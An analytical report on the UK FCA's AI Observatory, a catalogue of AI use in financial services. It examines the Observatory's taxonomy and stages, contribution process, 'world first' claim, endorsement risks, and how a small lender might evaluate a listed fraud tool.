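Payne worried that the industry would confuse activity with progress. A bank with forty experiments would have more to talk about than a bank with one system in daily use, but it might have changed its business less.

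The stage also determines which controls a system needs. A pilot may need performance tests, user feedback and a risk assessment. A system in production needs continuous monitoring, stronger governance and someone accountable for it. If a firm misjudges the stage, thousands of customers could depend on a system with controls designed for a trial.

However, Payne's seven terms do not form a clear sequence of stages. "Internal tool" describes who uses a system, not how developed it is, and a bank's staff might rely on one every day for years. The difference between a deployed system and a production-level solution is also unclear. A usable taxonomy would have to resolve these overlaps, or two people could easily put the same system at different stages.

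Huy Nguyen Trieu, a co-founder of CFTE, addressed the same problem at the event and presented the thinking behind the Observatory. According to CFTE's *Huy Nguyen Trieu*, his approach was to map each use of AI on two axes. The first is where an organisation applies AI, such as customer service, compliance, fraud detection or investment. The second is the value the AI creates, such as higher productivity, lower costs, better decisions, better outcomes for customers, stronger controls or new business models.

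Each axis adds information. Suppose two banks both use AI against fraud. One clears false alarms faster, so it needs fewer staff to review them. The other catches scams that previously got through. The banks match on the first axis but differ on the second, and that difference would matter to a third bank deciding what to build.

But neither axis records how mature a system is, which was the problem Payne and Trieu had both started from. A prototype for catching scams and a system that catches them for millions of customers would sit at the same point on the map. Trieu wanted people to be able to compare uses of AI by maturity and by risk, so the Observatory would have to record these separately for each entry. Maturity also affects the value axis, because the value of a pilot is still largely a forecast.

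Regulators elsewhere have similar trouble with comparison. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system, found no consistent view of what counts as AI, according to A-Team Insight's coverage of its report. Few jurisdictions publish aggregated findings on AI use. The Board suggested that authorities track the number and type of AI applications, separating predictive models from generative ones and systems that firms build themselves from those they buy. Trieu's axes cover neither distinction. The business task and the benefit are probably more useful to a small firm choosing what to do with AI, but a regulator worried that many firms depend on the same supplier has more need to know who built the system.

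Before the Observatory, *Business applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Leone de Castris, Laher and Ostmann, 2025) had proposed a framework for classifying uses of AI in businesses generally. The research, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, started from a similar complaint, that companies could not easily find clear information on how AI might make them more productive.

### How an organisation could contribute

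CFTE invited contributions from anyone who knew of real uses of AI in finance, including banks, insurers, asset managers, technology suppliers, start-ups, consultancies, regulators, trade associations and research organisations. Contributors did not have to run the systems they described, so a bank and its software supplier could each submit the same system, and the Observatory's team would have to spot the duplicate.

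To be relevant, a use had to involve "AI or related technologies" in a real organisational setting and have moved beyond "a purely conceptual idea". CFTE gave pilots, limited production and full production as examples of what qualified.

This rule excludes the earliest of Payne's stages, the idea. It is less clear whether it excludes proofs of concept and prototypes, since a developer may have built one without any organisation trying it in its work. The phrase "related technologies" is also vague. A bank could have software that forwards complaints to the right department using fixed rules written by people, and whether that belongs in a catalogue of AI depends on how strictly the team reads the phrase.

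CFTE named eight areas in which it was looking for examples:

- customer operations and engagement
- fraud detection and financial crime
- risk management
- compliance and regulatory work
- automation of operations
- data analysis and decision support
- supervisory or monitoring work
- AI infrastructure, tools and enabling technologies

AI infrastructure differs from the other areas because it supports work in them and is not a financial task in itself. Several of the other areas overlap. For example, a system that checks payments for signs of money laundering could plausibly come under financial crime, compliance or monitoring.

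The process had five steps:

1. The organisation registered its interest on a short form.
2. It gave brief details of itself and of the AI use it had in mind.
3. The Observatory's team reviewed this expression of interest.
4. The team could then invite selected contributors to provide more information.
5. The team could review and classify the use, and consider it for inclusion.

Registering therefore did not guarantee a place. CFTE said which kinds of examples were in scope, but not how the team would choose among them. None of the five steps involved testing the system, so the classification would depend heavily on how contributors described their own work.

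Contributors could decide how much to disclose and, if a case went forward, could mark information as public, anonymised or confidential. The Observatory could publish public information with the contributor's permission, and could use anonymised information in a description that did not name the organisation. The team could read confidential information but not publish it.

A bank with a new fraud model might use all of these options. It might say publicly that it uses AI against fraud, and let the Observatory describe an early setback without naming the bank. It would want to keep confidential which patterns the model looks for, since criminals could use that information to avoid detection.

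These options should bring in examples that firms would otherwise keep to themselves, but readers cannot ask an unnamed organisation how its system has performed since. It is also unclear whether the Observatory counts wholly confidential cases when it identifies trends. If it does, readers cannot check the trends against the entries they can see, and if it does not, the trends leave out the most sensitive uses of AI.

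### Theta Lake as the first test case

Theta Lake says its MiFID II compliance tool was the first test case for the taxonomy. MiFID II requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders. A large firm produces far more of these than its compliance staff could listen to or read, so it might want software to pick out the risky ones.

Two of the company's executives, Stacey English and Dan Nadir, presented the product at the April event. They described the risks that can go unnoticed in unmonitored communications and how Theta Lake uses AI to detect them. They said this protected firms and consumers, satisfied regulators and made operations more efficient.

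Theta Lake has not published the classification its tool received, but the public parts of the scheme show roughly how the tool would be classified.

The use case is monitoring a firm's communications for compliance with MiFID II. On the axis of where AI is applied, it belongs under compliance, but it would also fit CFTE's area for supervisory or monitoring work. Whoever classifies it needs a rule for choosing one area or permission to pick both. On the value axis, the best match is stronger controls. The company also claimed on stage that the product improves efficiency, which would add higher productivity or lower costs, but a seller's claim is weaker evidence of value than a customer's records.

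The stage is harder to assign. Theta Lake sells its software commercially, so the product is well past the pilot stage, but its customers may not be. One bank could be using it to monitor every call its traders make, while another is trying it on a single team. These would be separate implementations of the same use case, at different stages. A single entry for a supplier could therefore represent dozens of implementations, or none if the supplier is a start-up with no customers yet.

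Trieu's first axis would put Theta Lake and Corlytics together under compliance, much as the themes of the Digital Showcase did. The more specific description of the use case would help a buyer most because it separates the two, so the taxonomy's usefulness depends on how finely it divides the broad areas.

### One use case, three implementations

An invented example shows why the stage of each implementation matters. Three imaginary organisations all use AI to detect payment fraud:

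| Invented organisation | What its system does | Stage | Payments checked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Scores every card payment and blocks suspicious ones | Full production | 5,000,000 |
| Building society | Scores transfers to new payees, and staff decide which to stop | Limited production | 50,000 |
| Payments start-up | Scores a sample of payments but blocks none | Pilot | 1,000 |

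The catalogue would contain one use case and three implementations. The bank's system checks about 99% of the payments, while the start-up's system has not stopped any fraud because its developers are still comparing its scores with what later turned out to be fraudulent. A reader told only that three organisations use AI to detect payment fraud, which would be true, might think the three systems do comparable work.

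Changes in the count over time would mislead in the same way. If ten more start-ups each began a pilot of the same size, the number of implementations would rise from three to thirteen, while the number of payments checked would rise by only 0.2%. Payne warned about this confusion of activity with progress. If instead the building society extended its system to all its payments and let it block them automatically, that would matter much more to customers, but the count would stay at three.

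Counting only use cases would hide how common each one is. Fraud detection would count as one use case whether three organisations used AI for it or three hundred.

The three organisations would also learn different things from each other. The start-up could ask the bank what broke when its system began handling millions of payments. The bank would learn less from the pilot about running a system at scale, but it might find a new technique there. Visitors can look for the right kind of help only if the catalogue shows each organisation's stage.

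Even a system's stage does not show how much work it does. A small lender could have a fraud model in full production that checks 500 payments a day, half as many as the start-up's pilot. To compare adoption, a reader would need both the stage and a measure of scale, such as the number of payments or customers affected. Firms may be reluctant to publish such figures, and CFTE's invitation did not ask for them at registration.

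### How much of the taxonomy is public

The FCA has confirmed that the finished Observatory has a common taxonomy and distinguishes use cases from implementations. CFTE has described Trieu's two axes, the stages he and Payne listed, and the eight areas in its call for contributions. These are the ideas behind the taxonomy and the scope of the collection, but not the taxonomy itself.

Neither organisation appears to have published a full list of the categories with their definitions. Visitors may be able to see many of the category names on the platform, but they would need the definitions to classify borderline cases. It is also unclear whether the eight areas became the top level of the taxonomy, how they relate to the 150 areas of activity that the FCA cited at the launch, and whether Trieu's axes reached the final version unchanged.

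The rules for assigning a stage matter most, because contributors have a reason to choose a flattering one. A supplier would rather call a system "deployed" than a pilot. If contributors choose the label, it will mean different things in different entries. If CFTE's team chooses it, the team needs a written test, such as whether the system affects real customers and whether the organisation would notice if it stopped working.

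Stage labels also go out of date. A pilot described in April might have closed or gone into production by November, so each label needs a date.

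## November 2026: what the Observatory contains and whether it is a world first

The FCA opened the Observatory to the public on 19 November 2026. It said the catalogue's use cases came from more than 200 organisations and covered 150 areas of activity. In its announcement, the FCA said this gave firms, academics and innovators a "comprehensive view" of how financial services are adopting AI.

The FCA highlighted four kinds of example. Two, fighting financial crime and improving compliance, are established tasks. It called the other two, agentic payments and neurosymbolic AI, emerging technologies. The four can overlap. For example, a money-laundering check that combines a neural network with written rules would fit under both financial crime and neurosymbolic AI.

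The announcement does not name the organisations behind these examples or give the number of entries of each kind, so it is unclear whether agentic payments make up much of the catalogue or whether the FCA highlighted two or three pilots because they were new.

### What the two figures count

The FCA did not say how many entries the Observatory contains, and neither figure is that number. One organisation can have several uses of AI. Some of the 200 organisations may not use AI in finance themselves, because CFTE had also invited consultancies, trade associations and research organisations to contribute. Contributors could describe any real use they knew about, so an organisation in the count may not have supplied its own example.

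Most of the 200 organisations probably came from outside the AI Lab's testing programmes. The two groups in the Supercharged Sandbox had a total of 43 firms. The FCA had planned for no more than about ten firms in the first AI Live Testing group, and the second had eight. Even if all these firms are in the Observatory, they account for only about 60 of the 200. The others must have come through the AI Spotlight, CFTE's call to the wider industry, or some other route.

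The 150 areas of activity are harder to interpret. CFTE's call for contributions named only eight areas, so the 150 must be a finer division. If each organisation had contributed one example, there would be about 1.3 examples per area, and many areas would have only one, with nothing to compare it to. If each had contributed five, there would be about 1,000 examples, or nearly seven per area, which would make the Observatory much more useful for comparison.

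Such counts also depend on how finely each organisation divides the work. Singapore's Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF) reports that one bank, DBS, applies more than 1,500 AI models across over 370 use cases. That is more than twice as many use cases as the Observatory has areas of activity for the whole industry. DBS is presumably counting something narrower, so the two numbers don't show whether DBS or the Observatory covers a wider range of AI uses.

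### The three additions to the Digital Showcase

The FCA gives three examples of what the Observatory adds to the Digital Showcase. The Observatory sorts entries by a common taxonomy, separates use cases from implementations, and can reveal industry trends as they develop.

The separation depends on the taxonomy, because the Observatory can show two products as versions of one use case only if someone has first put them in the same category.

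The FCA explained the third addition least. It could be charts, a filter that visitors apply themselves, or written analysis by CFTE's staff. During development, CFTE promised "summaries, analysis and visualisation", but the launch announcement does not specify which of these the finished platform offers.

Spotting an *emerging* pattern also requires dates. Unless each entry records when the system started, the catalogue can show at launch which uses are common among its entries, but not which are growing. Visitors will have to wait for the FCA to add more entries and compare the catalogue at different times. Even then, a rise in agentic payments could simply mean that CFTE had looked for them.

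### What anyone can see and what needs an account

The Observatory is more open than its predecessor, the Digital Showcase. As late as October 2026, the FCA told visitors they could sign in to read the Showcase. Anyone can now browse the Observatory without an account, including journalists and consumer groups.

Visitors must register to see more detailed information or to request a demonstration directly from an innovator featured on the platform. The FCA gives only one example of the more detailed information, "target client information".

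A small insurance broker that wants an AI tool to recommend policies could use the platform's search and filters to find tools for insurance sales, then read the public part of each entry. By registering, the broker might also learn whether a supplier sells to small brokers or only to large insurers, assuming that "target client information" means the kinds of customer a product is for. It could then ask the supplier of any tool that looked suitable for a demonstration.

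The broker would need an account fairly early to check who a tool is meant for, since one meant only for large insurers is no use to her. The FCA did not list the other details that require registration. It also did not say in its announcement whether registration is free, or whether a student could register as easily as a bank.

The demonstration feature suits software suppliers because they have products to sell. A bank that built a fraud model for its own use has less reason to demonstrate it and may not want outsiders to see how it works. Requests will therefore probably go mostly to suppliers, even if banks account for many of the entries.

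### How a firm applies to be shown

The FCA says firms can apply to appear on the platform and that it will keep adding use cases. The link for applicants leads to a non-FCA website. The announcement does not include the selection criteria or how long a decision takes.

Before the launch, entries could reach the Observatory through either the AI Spotlight or CFTE's call for contributions. The Spotlight favoured products that differed from those already on the market, while CFTE did not ask for novelty.

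If the Observatory now uses the Spotlight's test, it will mostly collect unusual products, whereas CFTE's test would let it include the ordinary systems that handle most of the industry's work. The FCA describes the Observatory as a view of AI adoption, which fits CFTE's test better.

The FCA also promised firms accepted into the Spotlight faster entry to PathFin.ai, a programme in which financial institutions in Singapore share their experience of AI. It did not mention this benefit when it launched the Observatory, so a firm that wants it would need to check whether it still applies before choosing a route.

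Suppliers seem to help keep their own entries current. In a blog post written before the public launch, Theta Lake said it was maintaining its listings in both the Spotlight and the Observatory to reflect its expanding AI capabilities. Suppliers have more reason to add new features to their entries than to report that a customer has stopped using the product.

### Who built what

According to the announcement, CFTE created the taxonomy, built the repository and handled what the FCA calls "socialising the Observatory with the market", which presumably means telling firms about it and encouraging them to take part. The other partner, NayaOne, designed and developed the online platform, including the user interface, navigation, search and filters.

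The fault is probably in CFTE's part of the work if a compliance tool is in the wrong category, and in NayaOne's if the tool is in the right category but a search doesn't find it.

The FCA described its own role in less detail. It launched the Observatory under its own name, but the announcement does not identify who selects the firms, checks what they write about themselves, or removes entries for products that have closed. CFTE referred only to an "Observatory team" and gave one of its own email addresses for questions about contributing.

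The answer matters because both partners do business with the industry the catalogue covers, and some of their customers may well be in the Observatory. There is no evidence that this has influenced any entry, but published selection rules would let a rejected applicant check whether the team had treated it like everyone else.

### What an entry contains

The FCA did not publish a sample entry with the announcement. Judging by the FCA's description, an entry has a place in the taxonomy and belongs to a use case or an implementation. Some entries also include information about target clients, and some let visitors request a demonstration.

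Several other details would matter to a reader, and neither the FCA nor CFTE has said publicly whether entries include them:

- whether the system is a pilot or in full production
- which kind of AI it uses
- how many customers or transactions it affects
- what results it has had, and who measured them
- when someone last updated the entry

Public sources describe only one entry in any detail, Theta Lake's tool for monitoring communications. The description comes from Theta Lake and does not include the entry's wording or fields.

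An example from Singapore shows how much a short entry could convey. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses an AI tool to draft reports on how its clients acquired their wealth. According to a 2025 speech by a Singaporean minister, the tool cut the preparation time from ten days to one hour. From this, a reader learns which organisation is involved, what the tool does, that staff use it, and what resulted. The reader would still want to know who measured the time and how much checking the drafts need, but another private bank could already tell that the example was worth following up.

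### The response since the launch

The Observatory seems to have received little independent coverage in its first two weeks. The website wired-gov carried the FCA's announcement in full but added no reporting. No outside review of the platform appears to have come out by early December. The announcement naturally had no figures on visitors or demonstration requests.

Two weeks is too short for a firm to find a product there, test it and report the results, so the limited response is weak evidence about whether the Observatory is useful. But it means almost everything known about the platform comes from the organisations that made it.

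### The wording of the "world first" claim

The FCA called the Observatory a "world-first platform" in the headline of its announcement. In a note for journalists further down, it made the narrower claim that the Observatory is "the first resource of its kind for a regulator globally". It did not explain what it meant by "of its kind" or list the foreign resources it had compared.

The world-first claim can be tested against five criteria. The Observatory comes from a financial regulator, is open to the public, names organisations and has a common taxonomy, and the FCA intends to keep adding to it. Several older resources meet some of these criteria, and the closest is in Singapore.

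### Singapore's PathFin.ai

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the FCA's partner at the April demonstration, set up the PathFin.ai programme. MAS's deputy chairman, Chee Hong Tat (2025), announced an online "knowledge hub" for the programme in a speech on 9 October 2025, more than a year before the Observatory opened.

The hub began with successful use cases that industry participants had selected, in areas such as sales and marketing, customer operations, risk management, and engineering and technology. It also included lessons from the institutions that had deployed the systems, and Chee said it would feature case studies of how firms had redesigned jobs around AI. His reason for the hub was that firms should not all have to start from scratch, which is much the same reason the FCA later gave for the Observatory.

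Other descriptions match his. Fintech News Singapore called the hub a central repository of successful use cases, and IBF says PathFin.ai curates a library of proven AI solutions and best practices. The programme includes technology companies as well as banks and insurers. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Launches AI Knowledge Exchange Program* (2025) lists HSBC, Goldman Sachs and Amazon Web Services among the participants.

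PathFin.ai has also grown quickly, from over 80 financial institutions when Chee spoke to more than 200 by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New institute in Singapore to help financial sector adopt AI*. The FCA's figure of more than 200 organisations counts those whose use cases are in its catalogue, while PathFin.ai's counts participants, some of which may not have contributed a use case.

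The two resources also select their examples differently. MAS wants use cases that have succeeded and that other institutions have validated. CFTE accepted pilots for the Observatory, and nobody has to show that a system works. Singapore's approach is probably better for a bank that wants something safe to copy, while the Observatory is more useful for finding out what others are trying, including things that may fail.

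PathFin.ai clearly meets the first criterion, since a financial regulator runs it, and the last, since Chee promised to expand the hub progressively. It is less certain whether it meets the other three. MAS invited financial institutions and AI suppliers to register for the programme, which suggests the hub is for members, but it is unclear whether outsiders can read it. MAS has named participants, though individual entries may not name them. The hub groups its use cases by business area, but it is unclear whether it has a more detailed taxonomy within those areas.

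The FCA knew about PathFin.ai, the Observatory's nearest rival, when it claimed a "world first". The two regulators had announced their AI partnership in November 2025, and TechNode Global reported that it would build on PathFin.ai and the AI Spotlight so that firms in the two programmes could share solutions. In the same report, Rusu said the partnership would help raise the FCA's "global influence in a strategically competitive space", an ambition that the "world first" claim also supports.

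### Reports by other regulators

Other financial regulators have published reports on how firms use AI but have not built a catalogue. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has reported on its sandbox for generative AI, where banks try out systems under its supervision. Luxembourg's authorities published a thematic review of AI in their financial sector in 2025, and France's markets regulator, the AMF, published a report on AI use cases in 2026. The joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is also a report of this kind.

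These publications show that the FCA was not the first regulator to collect examples of AI use and publish what it learned. But a report is fixed once published, and readers cannot filter it by use case, add a new system to it or use it to ask a supplier for a demonstration. If "resource of its kind" means a searchable catalogue that grows, reports like these do not disprove the claim.

### Governments' registers of their own AI

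Governments published lists of AI systems well before the Observatory existed. UK public bodies publish algorithmic transparency records, which follow a standard template and describe which algorithmic tools each body uses and why. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases. Both cover public bodies' own use of these tools, whereas the Observatory covers a market that the FCA regulates.

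The US inventories are still useful for comparison because outsiders have examined them closely. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* used the Justice Department's list for 2025 to report that the FBI's AI use cases had risen from 19 to 50 in a year, and that 27 of the 50 were for law enforcement. Anyone could work this out because the department had published both years' lists with categories.

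But the same list left out much of what critics wanted to know. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, found descriptions such as "search tool" and "chatbot" vague. All but one of the FBI's high-impact systems came from suppliers that the inventory did not name. Three facial recognition entries had deployment dates in 2025, although the FBI had reportedly used the technology for years. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, criticised the department for reporting nothing about how it managed the risks.

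The Observatory could have the same weaknesses. Shared categories make entries easier to count, but a label such as "chatbot" is not very informative in any taxonomy. The Observatory may do better at naming suppliers, since suppliers are offering the demonstrations. It could easily do worse on risk management, because the FCA did not mention this information in its announcement and contributors choose how much to disclose.

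### How the resources compare

The table sets the Observatory beside the closest earlier resources, including the FCA's own Digital Showcase.

| Resource | From a financial regulator? | Open to the public? | Names organisations? | Common taxonomy? | Keeps growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Observatory (November 2026) | Yes | Yes, with an account for some details | Yes, though contributors could ask for anonymity | Yes | Yes, the FCA plans to add use cases |
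| Digital Showcase (June 2025) | Yes | Only after signing in | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, applications stayed open |
| PathFin.ai knowledge hub (October 2025) | Yes | Unclear | Participants yes, entries unclear | Groups by business area, otherwise unclear | Yes, MAS planned to expand it |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | No | Yes | Yes, public bodies | Standard template | Yes, as public bodies add records |
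| US federal AI inventories | No | Yes | Agencies yes, suppliers often not | Shared categories | Yes, in new editions |

The FCA's claim probably holds on the strictest reading, which requires all five features together, because no earlier resource is known to have all five. The main doubt is Singapore's PathFin.ai. If its hub is open to everyone, sorts its entries by a common taxonomy and names the organisations in them, then Singapore was first by thirteen months.

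The claim is false if it means only that no financial regulator had previously built an online repository of AI use cases. Both Singapore and the FCA had one in 2025. The FCA unveiled its Digital Showcase four months before Chee announced the hub, so it may have been ahead of Singapore, but with the Showcase rather than the Observatory.

The claim is weakest in the headline, where "world-first platform" leaves out the regulator. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic already had public, categorised lists of AI systems. The FCA could defend the headline by pointing to the financial content, but a reader who saw only the headline would overestimate how much was new.

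The public taxonomy and open access therefore best support the claim to be a world first, and a competitor could copy both. MAS is already planning a larger resource. On 25 June 2026 it announced a Future of Finance Institute to help the industry adopt AI and tokenisation, the representation of assets as digital tokens. Rahmat Lim's *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026) describes the institute's planned knowledge hub as an expanded repository of validated use cases, deployment playbooks and solution providers, for financial institutions of all sizes. MAS said it would give more details of the institute's strategy and governance later in 2026.

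## What a listing means for the firms shown and the firms looking

### The terms on endorsement and publicity

A listing in the Observatory does not mean that a firm or its AI has been approved. In its 2024 participation pack for the AI Spotlight, the FCA wrote that accepting a firm did not mean endorsing its business model or its AI, or attesting that either complied with present or future regulation. CFTE's 2026 call for contributions to the Observatory likewise ruled out "endorsement, approval, certification or regulatory validation" of any provider, product, organisation or implementation. According to a line at the foot of the same page, a listing does not imply authorisation either, which a listed software start-up may neither have nor need.

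The pack also restricted publicity. Accepted firms could post about the Spotlight on social media under an FCA hashtag, as long as they did not imply that the FCA endorsed their product. They needed clearance from the FCA's press office before issuing a press release that mentioned the AI Lab. The FCA also advised them to write "collaboration" instead of "partnership", presumably because "partnership" could suggest endorsement.

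The FCA was less careful with its own wording. It wrote in the launch announcement that it had developed the Observatory "in partnership with" CFTE. The announcement also has no disclaimer about endorsement, so a small firm that read only this would not learn that the FCA does not endorse any of the products. CFTE's call for contributions has no equivalent of the 2024 publicity rules, so it is unclear whether those rules bind firms in the Observatory.

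Firms can keep to such terms and still benefit from the FCA's name. In its blog post, Theta Lake wrote that it was "incredibly proud to be selected" for the Spotlight's compliance theme and acknowledged that the FCA did not endorse any specific solution. But it put this under a heading that included "What Good Looks Like", which echoes Rusu's speech unveiling the Digital Showcase. RegTech Analyst then ran the headline "Theta Lake earns FCA AI Lab spotlight for compliance", which makes the selection sound like a prize.

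Corlytics made a bolder claim in the announcement that Financial IT carried, directing readers to its page in a brochure that it said featured "some of the AI leaders in the industry". The FCA's selection criteria did not test whether a firm led its industry.

A busy buyer may well remember the regulator's name and forget the disclaimer. No one appears to have measured whether this happens with the Spotlight or the Observatory. The closest evidence is about investors and comes from another FCA programme, the Regulatory Sandbox.

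### What the Regulatory Sandbox did for fundraising

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether young financial technology firms raised more money after the FCA admitted them to its sandbox. Three of the four researchers worked at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, and the fourth at a French university.

The FCA picks firms it considers innovative for its sandbox, and investors might have backed them anyway, so comparing them with all other firms would mislead. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, since both had passed the same selection. They could do this because the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. After removing large companies and firms with incomplete records, they followed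 56 firms by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

Firms that had entered raised about 15% more capital than those that had yet to enter, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. In a typical quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising any money, and entry added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half. The earlier and later groups had followed similar trends before entry.

The researchers then matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The estimate was again about 15%.

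The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The sample is small, and in most quarters most firms raised nothing. To include those quarters, the researchers took the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and an estimate made this way depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. They also found a positive effect using statistical methods designed for data with many zeros.

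Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations. Entry to the sandbox might just be good publicity. It might act as a stamp of approval, giving investors information about a firm's quality that they could not easily get themselves. Or the help firms received there might make complying with regulation cheaper and less uncertain.

The researchers favoured the stamp of approval and the regulatory help as explanations. Young and small firms, which investors usually know least about, gained most. Firms also attracted more first-time investors and more US investors, who would have known less about a small British company. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law or finance gained less, which suggests that the FCA's guidance helped people without that experience more. The researchers argued that publicity alone should have benefited all kinds of firm equally.

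That argument doesn't fully rule out publicity. An unknown start-up has more to gain from attention than a famous bank does, and the researchers conceded in a footnote that publicity could help small and young firms most. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, which fits publicity as well as a stamp of approval. The result for chief executives with legal or financial experience is better evidence of regulatory help, since publicity should be worth about as much to them as to anyone else.

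A summary of the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents than comparable firms. No other researchers appear to have repeated the study on later groups or tried anything similar with the AI Spotlight.

### Why a listing probably counts for less

A firm in the sandbox had much more contact with the FCA than a listing in the Observatory requires. The FCA gave it a case officer, who helped design its test and guided it through the authorisation paperwork. The firm then tried its product on a limited number of customers, reported regularly to the FCA, and submitted a final report after six months. An investor could reasonably infer that someone at the FCA had looked closely at the business.

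Nothing comparable is known to happen before the Observatory lists a firm, and its team works from the contributor's own description. A listing therefore can't provide the regulatory help that seems to have mattered in the sandbox, and there is little basis for treating it as a stamp of approval. It gives the firm publicity, which the researchers thought was the least likely explanation for the sandbox's effect.

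A listing also distinguishes a firm less as the catalogue grows. The Observatory already covers more than 200 organisations, while the sandbox took about 25 firms at a time.

The study also measured investment rather than sales. A venture capital fund might invest in a promising company whose product does not work yet, but a lender buying a fraud tool needs it to work now. So even if a listing helped start-ups raise money, that would not show that their customers had chosen well.

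A listing could still have some effect, because people who see a regulator's logo don't always know how much the regulator has checked. If buyers treat the Observatory like the sandbox, weak suppliers will gain the most.

### Who gains from the listings

Suppliers gain visibility and requests for demonstrations at little cost, so they have good reason to describe their products favourably. A bank that lists its own system may instead want to look modern to investors and recruits.

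NayaOne also benefits from its association with the FCA. It won the Digital Sandbox contract through a tender, according to FF News' *NayaOne selected by FCA to build and operate Digital Sandbox*. It now uses the work in its marketing. The first figure on NayaOne's *The infrastructure behind AI in financial services*, a page aimed at banks and insurers, is the number of applications to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox. The page ends by inviting firms to prove their AI "where the industry does".

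An Observatory visitor who finds five fraud tools might then pay NayaOne to compare them. NayaOne's *IT’S THE PEOPLE, NOT JUST THE PLATFORM* advertises more than 350 suppliers whose products a client can test under a single contract, without months of procurement. It contrasts decisions based on "demos and promises" with decisions based on documented evidence. That contrast is fair, and it applies to the Observatory, where visitors can request demonstrations but are not known to receive test results.

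CFTE sells training to the same industry, and a catalogue of what firms are doing with AI is useful course material. Its work on the Observatory also brings it into contact with potential customers. In its announcement of the collaboration, CFTE wrote that one aim was to support innovation "while preserving regulatory independence", but it did not explain what safeguards would achieve this.

There is no sign of favouritism, and the FCA would probably struggle to find a capable partner with no customers in finance. But a simple rule would help, such as requiring a note on each entry whose supplier is a client of CFTE or NayaOne.

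The FCA argues that the arrangement widens access to market intelligence. Large firms can already buy this from consultants and research companies, or employ people to gather it. NayaOne's *From Proof-of-Concepts to Market Signals*, for example, offers analysts evidence from product tests about where suppliers fall short and where companies are moving their spending. A small lender is unlikely to pay for such research, so even a list of names and uses could save it weeks.

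The FCA does not endorse anyone it lists. If it had to test every product before listing it, the Observatory would be much smaller and slower to update, and a listing would become a form of approval whether the FCA wanted that or not. Without that testing, every visitor has to check the products themselves. A large bank has specialists for this, while a small lender may have one compliance officer, so the Observatory helps small firms catch up with large ones more in knowing which products exist than in knowing which ones work.

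### Overstated claims about AI

*AI washing* means exaggerating how much a product uses AI or how well its AI works. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over such claims. Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

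The FCA does not appear to have brought a comparable public case, but its good practice report describes overstating what AI can do as poor practice, according to The Paypers. Lewis Silkin describes a similar concern about firms that exaggerate to consumers how accurate or reliable their systems are.

Those warnings are for regulated firms. Many suppliers in the Observatory probably sell software to regulated firms without being regulated themselves, and they address businesses rather than consumers. If a supplier exaggerates, the buyer may have to rely on its contract and the general law on misleading statements.

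The Observatory's known procedures would not reliably catch a claim like Delphia's. A reviewer could place an AI system that picks investments in the right category without learning whether it used the data its owner described. The Spotlight did ask whether AI was essential to a product, but the FCA judged this from the application. Neither the FCA nor CFTE has said that anyone tests a listed system, asks its customers whether it works, or checks a performance figure against records. They may do some of this privately, but visitors have no grounds to assume they do.

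The FCA does arrange technical checks in AI Live Testing, where it works with Advai, which it describes as providing "independent technical evidence" about AI systems. Checking every entry in a catalogue of this size as closely would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to label each performance claim as the supplier's own, a customer's, or an independent tester's.

### What a small lender should check

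Suppose a small lender finds a tool in the Observatory that scores loan applications for signs of fraud. The supplier demonstrates the tool and says it is 98% accurate. The lender receives 5,000 applications a month, of which about ten are fraudulent.

The lender should first ask what "98% accurate" means. If the tool catches nine of the ten frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine applications, or about 100, it is right about 98% of all applications, as the supplier said. But a program that approved every application would be 99.8% accurate and catch no fraud. With the tool, the lender's staff would have to review about 109 alerts to find nine frauds. At 20 minutes each, that is about 36 hours of work a month, and around 100 honest applicants would have to wait.

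The supplier's results from another customer may not carry over either. At a lender where 1% of applications are fraudulent, the same tool would find 45 frauds among 144 alerts, so nearly one alert in three would be a real fraud instead of one in twelve. The small lender should ask how many frauds the tool catches and how many false alarms it raises, then run it on its own past applications, where it already knows the outcome. A month of data would contain only about ten frauds, too few to distinguish a tool that catches 90% from one that catches 70%, while a year would contain about 120.

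The lender should also check whether the false alarms fall unusually often on particular groups of customers, and record the test. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

Loan applications contain personal data, so the lender should find out where the supplier will store the data, how long it will keep them, and whether it will use them to train models for other customers. The lender also needs a lawful basis for sharing the data and should assess the risks to applicants before it starts. A trial on synthetic data avoids exposing real people's information, but the data can only contain the kinds of fraud that their makers knew to include. Applicants the tool flags need a way to challenge the result. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* treats explainable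 decisions and a means of contesting them as regulatory expectations.

The lender cannot hand its regulatory duties to the supplier. Herrington Carmichael points firms that rely on outside AI services to two chapters of the FCA's rulebook, SYSC 8 on outsourcing and SYSC 15A on operational resilience. SYSC 15A does not cover every small lender, so the lender should check which rules apply to it.

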